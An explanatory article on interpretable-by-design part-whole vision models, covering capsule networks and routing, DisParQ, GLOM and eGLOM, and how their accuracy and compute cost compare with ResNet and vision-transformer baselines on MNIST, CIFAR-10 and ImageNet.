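# The accuracy and scalability cost of interpretable-by-design part-whole vision models

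## Part-whole models and how their cost is measured

A part-whole model is a computer vision model that represents an object by its parts and the relations between them. Given a photograph of a bird, it might detect a beak, a wing and a tail in a plausible arrangement and derive the label from those. Most image classifiers are instead unconstrained networks, which are designed only for accuracy and use millions of learned numbers (weights) that people cannot interpret to turn pixels into a label. Researchers study part-whole models to find out how much accuracy, if any, a network loses by using parts that people can interpret, and whether the loss grows with the size of the problem.

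The idea behind part-whole models comes from psychology. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1979, which offered some evidence that people break complex objects into a hierarchy of parts, and to Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components (1987). Biederman proposed that a fairly small set of simple 3D shapes, called geons, can form virtually any object. The arrangement of the shapes matters as much as the shapes themselves. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle on its side is a mug, but the same cylinder with the handle across the top is a bucket.

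The part-whole relations in an image can be written as a parse tree, like that of a sentence. The object is at the top, its parts are below it, and their parts are below them, with a line joining each part to its whole. A network that built such a tree explicitly would be easier to inspect. If it mistook a gull for an albatross, an engineer could check which parts it had found and which link led to the error. Mitterreiter and colleagues describe the hope for models that people can debug and that need fewer weights, but their tests of one well-known design found no such tree.

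### Networks, backbones and heads

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Early filters detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so each value they compute depends on a larger region of the image. The usual baseline is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers and 25.6 million weights.

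A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a patch token. At that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. Most ViTs add a class token, which isn't tied to any square and gathers information about the whole image. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, and the network computes new mixing weights for each image. ViT-B/16 is the "base" size of ViT, with about 87 million parameters and 16-pixel squares.

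Researchers usually pretrain either kind of network on a large collection of images and reuse it, rather than train a new one for each task. Pretraining can use labels that people wrote or captions from the web, as in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Self-supervised learning uses only the images. One common method hides three quarters of the squares and trains the network to fill them in. Another trains it to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. Meta trained DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of vision transformers, without labels or captions, and much recent work on parts builds on them.

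The pretrained network then serves as the backbone, which extracts features, and a small head turns those features into class scores. Training can update the head alone, leaving the backbone frozen, or fine-tune the backbone as well. A linear probe is a single linear layer trained on a frozen backbone, and its accuracy measures how well the pretrained features already separate the classes. *Growing to See* (2026) uses a typical procedure, training seven linear heads in parallel on the same frozen features, each with a different learning rate, and reporting the best result. It selects and scores the best head on the same validation images, so the reported accuracy tends to be slightly too high.

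### Structure by design and analysis after training

In a model that is interpretable by design, people can read the quantities that produce the prediction. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) puts a readable layer on top of a frozen DINOv2 backbone. It assigns each location in the image to exactly one of 1,024 learned part concepts, allows at most 16 concepts per image, and adds a short code for how each part looks. A decoder then builds the image's final vector from this description alone, so anything the description leaves out cannot affect the label. This guarantee applies only from the readable layer onward, and how the backbone computes its features remains opaque.

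Post-hoc analysis looks for an explanation of a network after training, without changing the network. One popular method for vision transformers applies the classification head to every patch token as if it were the class token, then maps the patches' scores for a class such as "elephant". If the method works, the elephant's patches should score highest. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested this on dozens of pretrained models by counting the images in which the object's patches outscored the background on average. The share was 98.4% for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier but 2.0% for the CLIP model of the same size, so CLIP's map was nearly always inverted. The map was also inverted for some accurate ordinary classifiers, such as DeiT-S, a small transformer (1.4%). Nothing in these models' training forced the patches to be readable in this way, so an analyst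 has to check the method on each network before trusting it.

### The test sets

MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. AffNIST places those digits on a 40-by-40-pixel field and distorts them with random rotations of up to 20 degrees, shearing, scaling and shifts of up to eight pixels. Mitterreiter and colleagues train a model on undistorted digits until it reaches 99.2% on MNIST, then test it on AffNIST. The drop in accuracy measures how much distortion affects the model. smallNORB, which is used similarly to test changes in viewpoint, contains greyscale photographs of toys in five categories, taken from many angles and under varied lighting. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.

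Two other datasets have labelled parts. CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, many of which look alike, with 15 marked points per bird, so researchers can check whether a supposed beak detector locates beaks. PartImageNet outlines 40 classes of parts across many kinds of objects.

ImageNet-1k, the standard large test, has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers normally report top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images whose highest-scoring class is correct.

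Small datasets can hide large differences in accuracy. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 trained with the default recipe to one trained with the paper's improved recipe. The two networks scored 76.1% and 80.4% on ImageNet, but 98.2% and 98.3% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A tie on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a structured model would match its rival on a larger dataset.

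Strong unconstrained networks now score just below 90% on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a plateau in recent years. With linear probes on frozen backbones, it reports 88.4% for DINOv3, which has seven billion weights, 89.1% for SigLIP 2 and 89.3% for PEcore. SigLIP 2 and PEcore learned from images with text. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3% after training on billions of images from Facebook and Instagram. It calls this result the state of the art, but the model only matches PEcore's accuracy, although it uses smaller input images. Fine-tuned networks had already passed 90% by 2022. *Advancing Vision Transformer with Enhanced Spatial Priors* (2026) reports 86.6% with ImageNet-1k's own 1.28 million training images.

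### What counts as a cost

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a model can be interpretable without being any less accurate. Testing such a claim requires defining what counts as a disadvantage, and lower accuracy is only the easiest one to tabulate.

The accuracy gap is the accuracy of an unconstrained network minus that of the structured model, in percentage points. In the work of Pardyl and colleagues, a linear probe on a frozen DINOv2 backbone scores 83.4% on ImageNet. With a layer of part concepts between the backbone and the probe, the score is 83.2%, a gap of 0.2 points.

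Memory and compute requirements can rule a design out before anyone measures its accuracy. Capsule networks, whose units are small vectors meant to represent parts and wholes, use a procedure called routing to decide which part feeds which whole. Mitterreiter and colleagues compare routing with attention for a layer of *n* input and *n* output vectors, each of length *d*. Routing needs memory and time on the order of *n*²*d*², while attention needs memory on the order of *d*² and time on the order of *n*²*d* + *nd*². Ignoring constant factors, with *n* = 100 and *d* = 16, routing needs 2.56 million units of memory and the same number of units of time, while attention needs 256 units of memory and 185,600 of time. Routing therefore takes *nd*/(*n* + *d*) times as long as attention, about 14 times here, and this ratio rises with both *n* and *d*.

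Part-whole models may also fail to improve with scale. Unconstrained networks usually become more accurate with more layers and more data. Under the longest training recipe of Wightman and colleagues, ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers reach 71.5%, 80.4% and 82.0% accuracy. Mishra and colleagues saw accuracy climb steadily as they raised the number of distinct training examples from one billion to five billion. In contrast, Paik, Kwak and Kim found in 2019 that several kinds of capsule network did not become more accurate with depth. The accuracy gap between such a model and an unconstrained network could be tolerable at one size and bad at the next, so a single measurement is weak evidence of the gap at other sizes.

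A structured model may also handle fewer tasks. Siméoni and colleagues used one frozen DINOv3 backbone for classification, object detection, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation. Pardyl and colleagues list several part-based classifiers as limited to a single task, including ProtoPNet, which compares image regions with learned examples of parts, called prototypes. They made the list to show the advantages of their own method, which meets every criterion on it. Still, the single-task limit is hard to dispute, because a classification head that outputs 200 bird species does not output depth.

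### Comparing like with like

An accuracy gap depends on the baseline as much as on the structured model. In a hypothetical case, a team builds a part-based bird classifier on a recent self-supervised backbone, fine-tunes the whole model and reports 86% accuracy. The team could compare it with any of four unconstrained networks.

| Unconstrained baseline | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old convolutional network, old training recipe | 82% | −4 |
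| The same old network, better recipe | 85% | −1 |
| The recent backbone, frozen, with a linear head | 88% | +2 |
| The recent backbone, fine-tuned, with a linear head | 90% | +4 |

The team could report that part structure raises accuracy by four points or lowers it by four, depending on which baseline it compares the same model with. Only the bottom row isolates the effect of part structure, because the backbone, pretraining data and fine-tuning all match there. Even that comparison holds only if the team also put real effort into training the baseline.

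The choice of baseline can change the measured accuracy gap by several points. Published accuracies for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5% before Wightman and colleagues trained the unmodified network to 80.4%. The older weights are still in use, and *MAPS* (2026) lists a ResNet-50 at 76.13%. A structured model at 78% would be more accurate than that ResNet-50 but less accurate than the retrained one.

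Training both models with the same recipe does not fully solve the problem, because each architecture needs its own tuning. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has roughly as many weights. With the recipe tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 reached 79.9% accuracy and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the recipe tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 reached 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%. A structured model's measured accuracy may therefore understate what it could reach, since an unusual design has probably been tuned far less than a popular one.

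Pretraining also affects the baseline accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) ran linear probes on base-size backbones under one protocol and reported accuracies of 83.56% for DINOv3, 81.06% for a CLIP-type model and 80.53% for AM-RADIO, which combines several earlier models. The differences can be far larger with little training data. In an exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a linear head trained on 30 images scores 69.5% on a toy backbone and 98.1% on one pretrained on ImageNet.

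Pardyl and colleagues report that DisParQ beats DN-CBM, a model that predicts through a layer of readable concepts, by 3.7 points on ImageNet, but most of that lead comes from the backbone. DN-CBM uses CLIP, whose linear probe reaches 80.2%, 3.2 points below that of DisParQ's backbone, DINOv2. DN-CBM scores 0.7 points below the linear probe on its own backbone and DisParQ 0.2 points below, so the method accounts for only half a point of the lead. Backbone size also affects comparisons. DisParQ's 83.2% is about six points below PEcore's 89.3%, but a plain linear probe on DisParQ's base-size backbone does hardly better than DisParQ, so nearly all of that gap is unrelated to the use of parts.

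*DINOv2* (2023) reports that fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy by more than two points over a linear probe. The gain may be larger on specialised images because a linear head cannot adapt the features beneath it, a limit that *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) stresses for medical scans. A fine-tuned part model should therefore be compared with a fine-tuned baseline. Even the frozen DINOv2 backbone with a linear head reaches 90.4% on CUB-200-2011 in tests by Pardyl and colleagues, which is a high baseline for any bird classifier that uses this backbone.

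Very small differences in accuracy between models may be due to chance. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. On a separate test set of 10,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.23 points. If other models vary about as much, a gap of 0.2 points between two single runs is hard to distinguish from zero.

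## Capsule networks from digits to ImageNet

Capsule networks are the best-known attempt to build a parse tree into a neural network. Hinton and two colleagues introduced capsules in 2011, but their system needed someone to supply the geometric relations between parts and wholes. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described CapsNet, a network that learns those relations from labelled images. Most later capsule networks are variations on CapsNet.

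A capsule is a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. In CapsNet, the vector's length, which is always below 1, represents the probability that a particular part or object is present. Its direction represents the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties, such as the thickness of a pen stroke. An ordinary neuron outputs a single number, so it can't represent both presence and pose.

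Sabour and colleagues expected capsules to help with unfamiliar viewpoints. A convolutional network can handle an object that moves sideways, because it applies the same filters everywhere. For rotation, stretching and other changes, it needs either more filters or more training images, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of kinds of change. A capsule network could instead learn each part-whole relation once, as a matrix. Multiplying the pose of a nose by that matrix would give the pose of the face, whichever way the head tilts.

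### How CapsNet computes its answer

CapsNet has three layers. The first is an ordinary convolutional layer with 256 filters. The second, also convolutional, produces 1,152 primary capsules, 32 at each position of a 6-by-6 grid. Each primary capsule is a vector of eight numbers. The third layer has a 16-number capsule for each of the ten digits, and the longest of these vectors gives the predicted class.

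The links between the second and third layers are meant to form the parse tree. CapsNet computes them afresh for every image, using a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. Every lower capsule *i* produces a prediction, or vote, for the pose of every upper capsule *j*. The vote is **W**ᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ, where **u**ᵢ is the lower capsule's vector and **W**ᵢⱼ is a learned transformation matrix.
2. Coupling coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ set the weight of each vote. They come from scores *b*ᵢⱼ by the formula *c*ᵢⱼ = exp(*b*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*b*ᵢₖ), so each lower capsule's coefficients are positive and sum to 1 over the upper capsules. All the scores start at zero, which makes the coefficients equal.
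3. The input to each upper capsule is the weighted sum of its votes, **s**ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ**W**ᵢⱼ**u**ᵢ.
4. A squashing function changes the length of this sum but not its direction: **v**ⱼ = (‖**s**ⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖**s**ⱼ‖²)) × (**s**ⱼ / ‖**s**ⱼ‖). Long vectors end up slightly shorter than 1 and short ones close to zero.
5. The dot product of each vote with **v**ⱼ measures their agreement. CapsNet adds it to *b*ᵢⱼ and returns to step 2.

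Sabour and colleagues recommend three routing passes. The matrices stay fixed after training, while the coupling coefficients depend on the image. Each lower capsule's coefficients sum to 1, so a larger coefficient for one upper capsule leaves less for the others. If one coefficient gets close to 1, the part effectively has a single parent, as in a tree.

Suppose two lower capsules, "loop" and "stroke", feed two upper capsules, "6" and "9", and each capsule's vector has two numbers. The loop's vector is (0.6, 0.2), and the matrix linking it to "6" has rows (2, 2) and (1, 3). Its vote for "6" is therefore (2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2, 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) = (1.6, 1.2). The table shows this vote, three others chosen for the example, and the results of one pass.

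| Link | Vote | Coupling before | Agreement | Coupling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop to "6" | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.50 | 1.54 | 0.76 |
| Loop to "9" | (2.0, 0.0) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Stroke to "6" | (0.8, 2.0) | 0.50 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Stroke to "9" | (−1.0, 0.0) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.13 |

With every coupling at 0.5, the weighted sum for "6" is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Squashing reduces the length to 0.8 and gives (0.48, 0.64). The two votes for "9" point in opposite directions and mostly cancel. They leave (0.5, 0), which squashing shortens to (0.2, 0). The loop's agreement with "6" is 1.6 × 0.48 + 1.2 × 0.64 = 1.54, and its agreement with "9" is 2 × 0.2 = 0.40. Putting these scores into the formula in step 2 gives the loop new couplings of 0.76 to "6" and 0.24 to "9". In a second pass, the length of "6" rises from 0.80 to 0.91 and that of "9" falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

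During training, the loss pushes the length of the correct digit's capsule above 0.9 and the lengths of the others below 0.1. A small decoder network also learns to redraw the image from the 16 numbers in the correct capsule. When Sabour and colleagues changed these numbers one at a time, they found that one almost always controlled the width of the redrawn digit, and others controlled stroke thickness, skew or the size of the loop in a 6. A person can interpret these numbers, but they belong to the final capsules, which the labels tie to particular digits. Training does not tie the primary capsules to parts that a person could name.

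The same three authors published a second design in 2018, with a procedure called EM routing. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) explains that this design, unlike the first, gives each capsule a matrix for its pose and a separate number for its activation. Routing resembles expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that sorts points into clusters. One step divides each lower capsule among the upper capsules according to how well it fits them, and the next recomputes the upper capsules from their shares. The two steps alternate for a fixed number of rounds.

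### Results on small images

On MNIST, CapsNet had an error rate of 0.25%, averaged over three training runs. A convolutional baseline with about four times as many weights had 0.39%. The difference is 14 of the 10,000 test images.

Routing accounts for only part of that improvement. With a single pass, CapsNet's coupling coefficients stay at their equal starting values, so the single-pass results show how it performs without routing. Using three passes instead of one reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25% with the decoder, but without the decoder the error was 0.34% for one pass and 0.35% for three. Routing helped more on images of two overlapping digits, where three passes reduced the error from 7.5% to 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a convolutional baseline.

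The best early evidence for the theory behind capsules came from AffNIST, a dataset of distorted digits. Sabour and colleagues compared CapsNet with a convolutional network after both had reached 99.2% accuracy on undistorted digits. CapsNet scored 79% on AffNIST, and the convolutional network scored 66%.

CapsNet's error on the toy photographs in smallNORB was 2.7%, about equal to the best result at the time. On CIFAR-10, its error was 10.6%, even with seven networks combined. Sabour and colleagues compare this with the first results of standard convolutional networks on that dataset. They say capsule networks work better when they can account for everything in the image, and they attribute the weaker result partly to backgrounds that vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

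Later capsule networks did better. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (Zhao and Cheng, 2021) compares its design with earlier capsule networks and with a plain five-layer convolutional network.

| Network | smallNORB error | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet (2017) | 2.7% | 10.6% (seven networks) |
| EM routing (2018) | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Cluster routing, best variant (2021) | 1.57% | 7.37% |
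| Plain convolutional network | 3.76% | 7.90% |

The best cluster-routing variant was more accurate than the convolutional network on both datasets, with fewer weights. But that network had only five plain layers, so it was a weak baseline. The ResNet-50 of Wightman and colleagues has an error of about 1.8% on CIFAR-10, although it had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet.

Capsule networks have a clearer advantage on the narrow task of recognizing objects from new viewpoints. In a test on smallNORB, researchers trained networks on toys photographed from some directions, matched them at 96.3% accuracy on those directions, and then tested them on others. A convolutional network with 4.2 million weights scored 80.0% on the new directions. A capsule network with EM routing scored 86.5% with 316,000 weights, and one with cluster routing scored 86.9% with 246,000.

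### The step to ImageNet

The original CapsNet is far too large to use on ImageNet photographs. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, its two convolutions would produce a 104-by-104 grid with about 346,000 primary capsules. Each capsule would need a transformation matrix of 128 weights for each of the 1,000 classes. Mitterreiter and colleagues put the total for the routing layer at about 44 billion weights, up from 1.5 million for MNIST. At four bytes per weight, that layer alone would occupy 177 gigabytes.

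In 2019, Ahmed and Torresani designed *STAR-CAPS* to reduce the computation. They point out that the votes require many matrix multiplications even before routing starts. In a layer that slides a *k*-by-*k* window across the image, *n* lower and *m* upper capsules require *k*² × *n* × *m* of them, or 9,216 for a 3-by-3 window and 32 capsules at each level. STAR-Caps uses one matrix per lower capsule and shares the result among all the upper capsules. It replaces repeated routing passes with a small attention module that computes the weights in one pass, and a switch that either connects or disconnects each pair of capsules.

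Zhao and Cheng also removed the repeated passes. In their network, several matrices act on the same small neighbourhood of capsules and produce a cluster of votes for one upper capsule. The upper capsule receives an average of the cluster centres, each weighted in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its cluster's votes. If two clusters have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

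STAR-Caps reached a top-1 accuracy of 60.07% on ImageNet, and Zhao and Cheng's cluster routing reached 63.87%. In 2023, Mitterreiter and colleagues still gave 60.07% as the best capsule result, apparently unaware of the higher figure. Cluster routing trails ResNet-50 by 12 to 17 points, depending on how ResNet-50 is trained. Some of the gap is probably due to size, since the CIFAR-10 version of the cluster routing network has 2.9 million weights, about a ninth as many as ResNet-50. Even so, ResNet-18, which is much shallower than ResNet-50, can beat cluster routing by more than seven points.

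Both ImageNet networks have convolutional front ends. Zhao and Cheng's capsule layers come after a 64-channel convolution and a residual block, the basic unit of a ResNet. The front end already extracts features, so without a test of the same front end with an ordinary head, it's unclear how much of the 63.87% is due to the capsules.

These networks may also no longer represent parts and wholes in the way CapsNet was supposed to. In the reviews of STAR-Caps published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer asked whether it was still a capsule network or "just" a convolutional network with attention. Another noted that it reverses the direction of competition. Upper capsules compete for each lower capsule in CapsNet, which favours a single parent, whereas lower capsules compete for influence over each upper capsule in STAR-Caps, so one part can contribute to every whole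 at once. Both reviewers raised their scores after Ahmed and Torresani supplied results on distorted digits and new viewpoints, but the point about competition still holds. It also applies to cluster routing, because its weights sum to 1 over the lower capsules. To reach ImageNet, both designs gave up the competition between upper capsules that was supposed to produce a tree of parts and wholes.

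### The missing parse tree

A capsule network may not form a tree even when the constraint is in place. Mitterreiter and colleagues tested this by training 121 capsule network architectures, 81 on AffNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10. The networks had one to eight routing layers and used routing by agreement. Their squashing function responds more strongly to short vectors so that several layers can be stacked.

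If a network builds a parse tree for each image, its couplings should differ between images because different objects have different parts. For each lower capsule, Mitterreiter and colleagues measured the standard deviation of its coupling coefficients over many images. They divided this by the standard deviation under ideal routing, in which the capsule has exactly one parent in each image and uses each of the *n* possible parents equally often. The ideal value is √((1/*n*)(1 − 1/*n*)), or 0.35 for seven parents. Averaging the ratios and multiplying by *n* gives a rough count of the parents in use. The count is *n* for ideal routing and zero for couplings that never change. A capsule that switched evenly between two parents out of seven would score 2.9.

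In a digit-trained network with four routing layers, the scores from bottom to top were 4.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 3.8, averaged over ten training runs. The couplings in the two middle layers therefore hardly depended on the image. Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute the last layer's higher score to the class labels, which act on that layer directly. Routing varied even less in the two middle layers of a CIFAR-10 network, which scored 1.4 and 1.6.

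Mitterreiter and colleagues also found many dead capsules, whose vectors stay close to zero length for every image. In the digit networks, 7% of capsules were dead in the second capsule layer, 56% in the third and 63% in the fourth. In one deeper network, 29 of the 32 capsules in a layer were dead. The CIFAR-10 network had only six live capsules in each of two layers, too few to give each of the ten classes its own capsule. The primary capsules, by contrast, were all active for every image. A capsule that represented a particular part would be inactive when that part was absent.

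Dead capsules do not recover because their gradients vanish. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that weight. The gradient of a transformation matrix is proportional to the output of the lower capsule that feeds it, and the gradient that reaches that capsule is proportional to the weights in the matrix. If the output and the weights both become small, the updates are too small for either to grow again. Capsules in the final layer avoid this because the loss depends directly on their lengths.

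Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested whether a capsule's length stays the same when the viewpoint changes, as the theory requires. They rotated, sheared, scaled and shifted digits and correlated each capsule's lengths before and after. A correlation of 1 would mean that the lengths kept the same pattern across images. The correlation fell as the distortions grew, in every intermediate layer and for every type of distortion. It also fell for the primary capsules of the original CapsNet, so the problem begins before the routing.

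These experiments covered only routing by agreement. Everett and colleagues looked for dead capsules in three other methods: EM routing, a Bayesian variant of it, and self-routing, in which a small learned network computes the couplings without measuring agreement. They trained networks with one to ten additional capsule layers on five datasets, and counted a capsule as dead if its average activation was at most 0.01. Deeper networks had more dead capsules, and accuracy tended to fall as that number rose. Self-routing was affected least, although it did not benefit from depth either.

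Their most extreme case was a ten-layer EM network trained on ImageWoof, a set of ImageNet photographs of ten dog breeds. After the first round of training, some capsules were dead and others highly active. After 50 rounds, all of them were dead and accuracy was 11.9%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A three-layer EM network trained on MNIST kept its capsules active and reached 98.7%. Dead capsules may not be the cause of the lower accuracy, since both could result from gradients too weak to train the network.

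### Whether routing improves accuracy

Routing could still be worthwhile without producing a tree if it made networks more accurate. Mitterreiter and colleagues report that routing algorithms did not improve classification accuracy in a 2019 study by Paik, Kwak and Kim. They also report that removing dynamic routing made a capsule network more robust to distortion in a 2020 study by Gu and Tresp.

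Mitterreiter and colleagues ran a similar comparison, replacing the computed couplings with fixed, equal ones. On AffNIST, all 21 networks they list were more accurate with fixed couplings, by three to eight percentage points. The best networks scored 88% with routing and 92% without it. AffNIST is the test on which CapsNet first seemed to confirm the theory, so this result suggests that CapsNet's robustness did not come from routing.

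On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Mitterreiter and colleagues' figures show that routing was more accurate than fixed couplings in 19 of 21 networks, usually by one to three percentage points, and equally accurate in the other two. They nevertheless write that fixed couplings are more accurate there too. In three of the deeper networks, accuracy was between 13% and 21% with fixed couplings and at least 66% with routing. Routing may help somewhat on more complex images, or it may just make deeper capsule networks easier to train.

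Zhao and Cheng found a much larger effect. When they fixed the weights in their cluster-routing networks and retrained them on CIFAR-10, the error of one variant rose from 7.89% to 32.96%, and the errors of the other three rose by similar amounts. This does not necessarily contradict Paik and colleagues, because the two kinds of network get their nonlinearity from different sources. CapsNet still has its squashing function when the couplings are fixed. Cluster routing has no squashing or other activation function between its capsule layers, so the image-dependent weights supply most of its nonlinearity. Without nonlinearity, a stack of layers can compute no more than a single layer could. When the weights are fixed, the only nonlinearity left is layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The experiment therefore shows that the network needs its image-dependent weights, but not that it needs them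 to assign parts to wholes.

### The hardware argument

In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two systems researchers at Google, argued in "Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut" that hardware and compilers designed around ordinary networks had held capsule networks back. On this view, the poor results on large datasets are due more to the available tools than to the idea.

The work on ImageNet gives this some support. Ahmed and Torresani identify the amount of computation required as the main obstacle to using capsules on large datasets. Zhao and Cheng wrote their voting step as a convolution partly because TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software libraries for neural networks, run convolutions very efficiently. A design that cannot use such an operation will run slowly, even if it needs no more arithmetic than one that can.

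However, slow tools are not why capsule networks fail on tiny images. Xi, Bing and Jin (2017), in *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data*, adapted CapsNet to CIFAR-10. Their basic model reached 68.93%, but adding one more capsule layer reduced accuracy to 10.11%, no better than guessing. The networks of Mitterreiter and colleagues all fitted on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. With one to six routing layers, their best accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 78%, 79%, 77%, 69%, 49% and 43%, respectively. These networks finished training and still performed badly, so faster hardware would not have prevented the dead capsules.

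A weaker version of the defence is more plausible. Slow training limits how many ideas researchers can try, and Xi and colleagues had to leave out a promising combination of two changes for lack of computing power. Everett and colleagues point out that stacking layers also failed in early convolutional networks, until researchers found ways to keep information flowing through deep stacks. One remedy was the skip connection, which carries a layer's input past it unchanged. They cite a capsule network with skip connections whose accuracy fell less as it got deeper, but did not rise. Better tools might have led researchers to other remedies, but there is no direct evidence of this, and Hinton's next proposal, GLOM (2021), dropped routing.

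## GLOM and the networks built from it

GLOM is a design for a vision network that would build a parse tree for each image without routing. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) called it an "imaginary system" and said he had no working version.

GLOM addresses a problem that capsule networks handle awkwardly. Every image needs its own parse tree, but a neural network can't create new neurons for the nodes of each tree. A capsule network instead reserves a group of neurons in advance for every type of part that might appear in each region. Hinton considers this the fundamental weakness of capsules, because it forces a hard decision about which parts belong to the same type. A car headlight and an eye, for instance, look alike and occupy similar positions in their wholes. A single capsule for both can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face,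 but with separate capsules the network can't make use of the similarity.

GLOM instead reserves neurons for locations in the image. Any part can then appear at any location, and the vector there indicates which part it is.

### Columns and islands

Each location in GLOM has a column of vectors, one for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. Hinton suggests about five levels. A column over a nostril might contain vectors for the nostril, the nose, the face and the person. All columns use the same weights.

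GLOM treats a still photograph as a series of identical video frames and updates every vector at each step. The new vector is a weighted average of four things:

1. A bottom-up prediction, which a small neural network computes from the vector one level below in the same column.
2. A top-down prediction, which another small network computes from the vector one level above.
3. The vector's own previous value.
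4. An average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, in which similar vectors count for more.

The last of these is a simple form of attention. At a given level, the weight of location *y* for location *x* is *w*ₓᵧ = exp(*β* **L**ₓ·**L**ᵧ) / Σ_z exp(*β* **L**ₓ·**L**_z), where **L**ₓ is the vector at *x*, the sum covers all the locations that *x* attends to, and *β* controls how sharply the weights concentrate on similar vectors. A standard transformer uses learned matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. GLOM uses the vector itself for all three, so this step has no learned parameters.

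Averaging similar vectors makes them more similar, so over several steps neighbouring locations should settle on nearly identical vectors, forming what Hinton calls an island. Each island represents one node of the parse tree, and its parent is the island one level up that covers the same locations.

Suppose two locations in a photograph fall on a nose, two on a mouth and one on the wall behind. Each location's vector has two numbers, *β* is 1, and every location attends to all five. The table shows the effect of one round of averaging, leaving out the other three contributions.

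| Location | Part level, before | Part level, after | Object level, before | Object level, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose (two locations) | (3, 0) | (3.00, 0.00) | (2.0, 1.0) | (1.84, 1.16) |
| Mouth (two locations) | (0, 3) | (0.00, 3.00) | (1.6, 1.4) | (1.81, 1.19) |
| Wall (one location) | (−2, −2) | (−2.00, −2.00) | (−2.0, 1.0) | (−1.99, 1.00) |

At the object level, a nose location's vector has a dot product of 5 with itself, 4.6 with a mouth location's vector and −3 with the wall's. About 60% of each nose location's weight therefore goes to the nose locations, 40% to the mouth locations and almost none to the wall. The nose and mouth vectors become nearly equal, and the four locations begin to form a face island. At the part level, the dot product between nose and mouth is zero, so their vectors stay distinct. Together, the two levels form a small tree with a face at the top and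 a nose and a mouth below it.

The top-down network has to recover different parts from the shared face vector. It also receives the location as an input, so it can produce a nose vector in one place and a mouth vector in another.

Hinton proposed training GLOM to fill in missing regions of images, with an extra reward for new vectors that match the bottom-up and top-down predictions. This reward can lead to collapse, in which all the vectors become alike and the islands carry no information. One remedy he discusses is contrastive learning, which pushes apart vectors that should differ.

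Hinton expects the islands to be easy to find, but he doesn't expect people to be able to read the individual numbers in a vector, because the network also has to represent uncertainty. GLOM would therefore be interpretable by design through its map of islands, if the islands correspond to real parts.

### A test with ambiguous parts

In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a simplified version of GLOM called eGLOM. Each of its "images" is a set of ellipses rather than pixels, and the network receives six numbers describing each ellipse's position, rotation and scale. Every object consists of five ellipses, arranged as a face, a sheep or one of 20 random shapes.

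A single ellipse could be an eye, a mouth or part of a sheep, so it is weak evidence about the whole. The bottom-up network has to produce a vector that leaves several possibilities open, and attention has to find the one that the ellipses share. In capsule networks with EM routing, by contrast, a part's votes stay fixed while the network searches for clusters among them.

Culp and colleagues trained eGLOM on 500,000 examples. It could separate two objects in an image only with attention, but then did so even when they overlapped heavily. When they moved and rescaled one or two of an object's ellipses, eGLOM still identified the object and restored the ellipses to nearly their correct shapes. It also retained some ability to recognise objects at rotations missing from its training data, although its errors grew.

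The baseline was a plain autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. On images of one object drawn from the 20 random shapes, its average squared error for the whole object was 0.01, compared with 0.000026 for eGLOM. The autoencoder had more than twice as many weights and received the ellipses in a fixed order, which made its task easier. It is still a weak baseline, and Culp and colleagues say a transformer would be a more informative one.

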